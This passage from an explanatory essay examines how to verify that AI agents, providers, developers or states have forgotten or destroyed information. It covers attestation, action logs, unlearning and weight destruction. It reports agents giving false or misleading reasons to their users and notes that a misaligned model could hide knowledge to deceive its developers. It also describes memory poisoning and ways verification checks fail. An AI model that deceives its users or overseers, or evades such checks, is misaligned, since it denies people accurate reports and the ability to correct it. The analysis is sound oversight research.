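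Stephenson and colleagues propose running the seller's own agent inside the TEE. In that case, the check has to come before the seller sends the agent there with the secret. The agent then doesn't have to judge its surroundings, and the seller can tell it how much to disclose.

Code can check an attestation quickly. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, the check took about five milliseconds. The researchers altered the attested program in 10 tests, the attestation in 100 and the agent's response in another 100, and the check detected every change. WhatsApp already has the user's device check the attestation while setting up a connection to send a request to its sealed AI service, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025).

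Forough and colleagues note that MCP and A2A, two common standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another, don't include attestation, so developers have to add this protection.

### Proving what an agent has done

The same approach can test an agent's claims about its own actions, which would be useful in a negotiation because agents can mislead without being told to. In the tests by Taraz et al., 107 of the 135 agents that tried to keep their users away from the colleague gave false or misleading reasons.

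*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system in which a separate service records an agent's actions in a log that the agent can't write to. When the agent claims to have done something, it attaches the relevant records. The receiver's software then marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed, and it never marks a claim as proven if the only support is the agent's word.

Ghosh tested the system on 712 false messages. It rejected 626 and accepted another 76 with a warning that they were unproven. It wrongly accepted the remaining 10, all of which cited something that had happened but was no longer true. For example, an agent could show that some software had passed its tests, although the code had since changed and now failed them.

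Forgetting is hard to prove with such a system. The buyer's agent could prove that it deleted a note on Tuesday, but it might have written the figure down again on Wednesday. Ghosh acknowledges that the system can't prove that a past state still holds. It can't prove that something is absent either, because the sender chooses which records to show.

### What the code leaves to judgement

The checking code can be wrong. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, examined widely available software for verifying attestations. One component accepted old reports because it never compared the challenge in the report with the one it had just sent. After Sokolov changed one line and added a rule, the software accepted a report in its original session and rejected the same report when it was replayed.

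The attested program can also have faults that a valid attestation doesn't reveal. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems, eight of them serious, that auditors found before WhatsApp's sealed service launched. The service loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta could have used those settings to load code that logged every message, and the attestation would still have passed. Meta fixed this and the other serious problems.

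Outsiders looking for such faults must be able to build the program from its published code and get the same measurement, or they can't know that the code they read is the code that runs. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress on this but finds it difficult.

Most people won't do this work themselves. *Proof-of-Guardrail* expects casual users to rely on the judgement of a community of researchers and testers. A language model could help by reading the code, preferably before the talks begin, when other reviewers have time to check its conclusions and no buyer's agent is pressing for an answer.

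In the car sale, the reviewers would have to decide whether the program erases everything that could reveal the seller's minimum, including the transcript, summaries and plans. They would also have to look for ways the buyer's private instructions could get the figure out. The checking program can confirm that the buyer is running the version the reviewers approved, but if they overlooked a summary that this version saves elsewhere, the checking program will still approve it every time.

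## How much a safety promise can rest on forgetting

If the buyer's agent secretly keeps the seller's minimum price, the seller can lose about $1,500. Some safety promises also depend on forgetting, and a kept copy could do far more harm. A company might promise that a public model no longer knows how to help make a biological weapon, or a government might promise that it has destroyed a dangerous model. Checkers have much the same kinds of evidence for these promises as for a promise to forget a car price, so how far they should rely on that evidence depends on how much harm a single failure could do.

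Governments have reasoned this way about weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares two treaties. States wouldn't agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. But they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that a secret violation would seriously threaten them.

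### Fault and deceit after a passed test

Suppose that 80% of the holders that promise to forget something do, 15% keep it because of a fault and 5% keep it deceitfully. A test passes 99% of those that forgot, 5% of the faulty ones and 99% of the deceitful ones, because they imitate honest holders. Out of 10,000 holders, these numbers remain after one test and after an independent repeat.

| Holder | Before testing | Passed once | Passed twice |
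|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot | 8,000 | 7,920 | 7,841 |
| Kept it by fault | 1,500 | 75 | 4 |
| Kept it by deceit | 500 | 495 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,490 | 8,335 |

After a holder passes the test once, the chance that it has kept the information through a fault falls from 15% to about 0.9% (75 out of 8,490). The chance that it has kept the information deceitfully rises from 5% to 5.8%, because most faulty holders fail the test and almost no deceitful ones do.

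Repeating the test doesn't help detect deceit. There were 16 honest forgetters for every deceitful holder, and the test passes both at the same rate, so the ratio stays 16 to 1 however often the test is repeated. The chance of deceit settles at one in 17, or 5.9%. Even for faulty holders, a repeat helps only if it could catch something the original test missed, and a test that doesn't cover backups will miss the same backup every time.

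To lower its estimate of the chance of deceit, the checker needs evidence that appears at different rates for honest and deceitful holders, such as reports from employees. In the earlier whistleblower example, the risk of exposure within three years was 45%. If every deceitful holder ran that risk, three years without a report would lower the estimate from 5.8% to about 3.3%. Harack and colleagues likewise recommend combining methods with different weaknesses.

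### Hazardous knowledge in a released model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and change it. A company that promises that it has removed hazardous knowledge from such a model is in effect promising that nobody can easily restore the knowledge in a copy the company does not control.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts releasing a model's weights with running the model as a service. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

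Brief retraining can undo most unlearning. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences that outside testers have examined withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Even a defence that lasted for thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome.

The developer gains by passing the test, because it can then release the model, and it may be able to pass without lying. Few developers report how well their open-weight models resist tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile retraining tests before release. They warn that this lack of reporting encourages superficial safeguards that look good in ordinary evaluations. After release, the people with the most to gain from restoring the knowledge are those who want to misuse it, and they have made no promise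 to leave it forgotten.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that unlearning could fail even if it removed every fact on the company's list, because a model's dangerous abilities depend on combining many pieces of knowledge. A model that has forgotten a particular way to attack a computer could work it out again from basic programming concepts. To prevent this, the company would have to remove those concepts too, along with everything useful that depends on them.

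The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data kept their unrelated abilities without working out the missing material about biological threats, which is some evidence against the strongest version of this argument. But those models were small, and a more capable one might work out more of what was removed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics, and that one attempt to use it on gpt-oss was ineffective.

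Forgetting can also remove knowledge a model needs to behave safely. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that no longer understands a type of security flaw and so can't recognise or avoid it in new situations. They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because a request to delete someone's data identifies specific records.

They also suggest making models forget facts about their own training and testing, which a misaligned model could use to deceive its developers. In that case, the model itself might gain by hiding the knowledge, so its answers would be poor evidence that it had forgotten.

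Testers have better access here than for the other promises because they can examine the weights directly, but they have to do so before the release. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper about personal data in trained models, raises the question of how an assessment made at release can allow for attacks that people will develop later.

### Sensitive inputs that a provider promises not to keep

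A promise not to retain information holds only if the information is absent from every log, backup and derived memory, and from any outside tools the promise covers. Even a well-meaning provider has reasons to keep data, such as training models, fixing faults and catching misuse.

One kept record usually harms one customer. Suppose a leak would cost that customer $10,000, and one in ten providers that keep the data eventually leak it. A provider that has passed the test above still has a 6.7% chance of having kept the data, by fault or deceit, so the customer's expected loss is about $67. Many customers would accept that for a useful service. But the provider's other customers face the same risk at the same time, so a regulator has more reason to worry than any one customer does.

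Retained information can also affect what an agent does. Ding and colleagues describe a stored password or access key that still works long after the user meant it to expire. An attacker can plant a false memory in an ordinary conversation and have it take effect weeks later. Checking the agent's latest instructions won't reveal the harmful record, because it is already in storage.

Before sending anything, a customer can ask for attested hardware and published code, which are the strongest evidence available at that point. If the provider offers neither, the customer has to rely on audits, employees who speak up and the provider's fear of penalties.

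### Secrets that agents share to reach agreements

Agents could make more agreements if they could show that they had forgotten what they learned in the process. Schlegel and Sun point out that an auctioneer who credibly forgets the losing bids can't exploit them later. Forgetting could also speed up bargaining. Negotiators sometimes hold out to build a reputation for stubbornness, but they can't build one if the other side forgets their earlier offers.

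The owner of a secret can at least estimate the possible loss before deciding whether to disclose it to a party that would gain by keeping it. If there is a 6.7% chance that the buyer's agent keeps the seller's minimum, and the seller would lose $1,500 if it did, the expected loss is about $100. Disclosure is then worthwhile if the seller expects to gain more than that from it. For a secret worth millions, 6.7% would be too low an estimate, because more recipients would be tempted to keep it.

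States face the same problem when they share knowledge about AI. Harack and colleagues expect better verification technology to help only marginally over the next few years, because the state that shares the knowledge must still be willing to risk its misuse. Inspections can also expose secrets. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that they would learn how his security forces worked and that foreign powers would use this against him, and nobody could have credibly promised him that the inspectors would forget what they learned.

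### Destroying a model's weights under an agreement

Governments may one day agree to destroy a model that could cause a catastrophe or help build another model that would. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that they would find it very hard to confirm that the model was gone, and calls verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem".

The weights of the largest open models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also produces many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save its weights repeatedly. Even a tamper-proof log of all these copies might not be enough, because a developer could try to extract the weights from secure hardware by measuring physical signals the chips give off. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider, because the developer has the chips.

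The incentive to cheat is also much stronger here, because a state that secretly kept its copy after its rivals had destroyed theirs would have a large advantage. Even a state that deleted everything couldn't prove it, so its rivals might keep their own copies as insurance.

Harack and colleagues describe three ways inspectors check claims that something doesn't exist. They examine a state's declared sites and activities, look for anything it left out, and account for inputs in limited supply. The last method works fairly well for ruling out hidden training. Suppose a state has 100,000 AI chips and inspectors can account for 97,000 of them. If training a dangerous model takes at least 10,000 chips, the missing 3,000 are too few. But Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The missing chips could therefore run many instances of a hidden copy.

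A small chance of deceit also grows quickly when several parties hold the model. If ten companies have each passed the test above, and each independently has a 5.8% chance of having deceitfully kept a copy, the chance that at least one did is

$$1-(1-0.058)^{10} \approx 45\%.$$

Supporters of verification reply that arms control has never required certainty. Harack and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who said of a 1987 missile treaty, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but still considered its layers of checks good enough. The comparison with missiles is only partly reassuring, because a state that hides one copy of a model, unlike one that hides a missile, can make as many more as it has chips to run.

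The best evidence would show that the weights never left a place that inspectors were watching. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose could help by recording a hash of everything that leaves. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of claims. But monitoring has to start before training does. Barnett warns that someone may already have taken a copy by the time surveillance begins.

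### One layer of protection, or false confidence

Imperfect forgetting can still reduce harm if it stops most of the people who would otherwise try to misuse a model, even if some experts get around it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training models to lack dangerous abilities can make them substantially safer, though they may lose some beneficial uses. Barez and colleagues accept unlearning as one part of a larger safety system.

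Combining safeguards helps most when a company runs the model itself. Suppose that unlearning, a filter on the model's answers and monitoring of its users each miss one harmful request in ten, independently of one another. Only one harmful request in 1,000 then gets past all three. If the company releases the weights, users can switch off the filter, and nobody monitors them. Unlearning is then the only safeguard left, and it is less reliable than before because users can retrain the model, and a short round of retraining may undo it.

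Critics also worry that a reassuring result will lead people to release models they would otherwise withhold. Suppose a company has 100 risky models and, without unlearning, releases ten and withholds the rest as too dangerous. It then adopts an unlearning method that works four times out of five, and feels confident enough to release 80. Sixteen of those still have the hazardous knowledge, compared with ten when it didn't use unlearning. If the company had used the method but released only the original ten, two would still have it.

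The measurements behind such decisions can be fragile. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026) describes an audit of 263 released models. A harmless recalibration changed some models' scores on abilities they were supposed to keep, but not their scores on the forgotten data. The auditors also couldn't reproduce one of the published forgetting scores. *Forgetting That Sticks* warns policymakers not to overlook failures that appear when companies compress unlearned models, especially when unlearning is used to certify that a model is safe.

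Both sides could accept unlearning for a model that a company would release without it. They disagree about whether unlearning can justify releasing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous, and on current evidence it can't. A company can check whether it is relying on unlearning by asking if it would still release the model had the unlearning failed completely.

### Promises that can avoid forgetting

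Some of these promises can be redesigned so that the holder never has the information, or so that a kept copy is less useful.

| Promise | Who gains by cheating | Harm from one kept copy | Best available evidence | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A released model lacks hazardous knowledge | A developer that wants to release it; later, anyone who wants to misuse it | Possibly mass harm, with no recall | Retraining tests before release | Never teach the model, or don't release the weights |
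| A provider keeps no sensitive inputs | The provider | Usually harm to one customer | Attested hardware with published code | Process the data on the customer's own device |
| Agents forget shared secrets | The other party | The value of the secret | Attestation before disclosure | Reveal only the result |
| A company or state has destroyed a model's weights | The company or state | Possibly a catastrophe | Monitoring that began before training, and reports from insiders | Never train the model |

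Arrangements for sharing secrets are the easiest to redesign, because a trusted program can compare the two sides' limits and report only whether they overlap. For states, Harack and colleagues propose a data centre whose hardware and software both sides have checked. It would run agreed computations without revealing the underlying data. The program must still erase its inputs, but neither side ever receives the other's secret.

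A provider can avoid holding sensitive inputs if a model small enough to run on the customer's device can do the work. The provider can also use an agent that starts afresh with each task. Ding and colleagues observe that such an agent has no old memories to correct or delete. The customer loses the convenience of an agent that remembers them, and still has to check that the provider clears its logs too.

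A company that plans to release a model can filter hazardous material out of its training data, but this may not stop the model from learning that material quickly later. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, rescaled some of a filtered model's weights without changing its answers. The model then learned a set of hazardous biology questions about as fast as an unfiltered model. An outsider would also struggle to confirm that the filtering was complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors might be able to verify a rule covering 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily a rule covering all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computing power.

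*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to remove hazardous knowledge from existing models made up of many sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few process each piece of text. The developer moves the knowledge into a few experts and leaves those out of the public version. Most of the removal survived ordinary further training. The developer still has the full model, so it must now promise to keep the missing experts secret. It could instead keep all the weights private and offer the model only as a service, which would let it add filters and withdraw the model later.

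Weights are the hardest case, because the only complete redesign is not to train the model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty on this principle, to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. They acknowledge that the treaty would give up some benefits of AI and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

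The chip limit would do much more to prevent training than to stop someone from running a hidden copy. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. The limit on training would also weaken over time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs ten times the permitted amount today would come under the limit in about two years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest. For this reason, the draft treaty also restricts research, which is harder to monitor than chips.

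If a dangerous model already exists, governments can try to make hidden copies harder to use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests models that run only on particular hardware, so stolen weights would be of little use without it. Casper and colleagues doubt this is practical for most open models, because it requires specialised, secure machines. Without this restriction, governments would have to watch every group of chips large enough to run the model for as long as someone might still have a copy.
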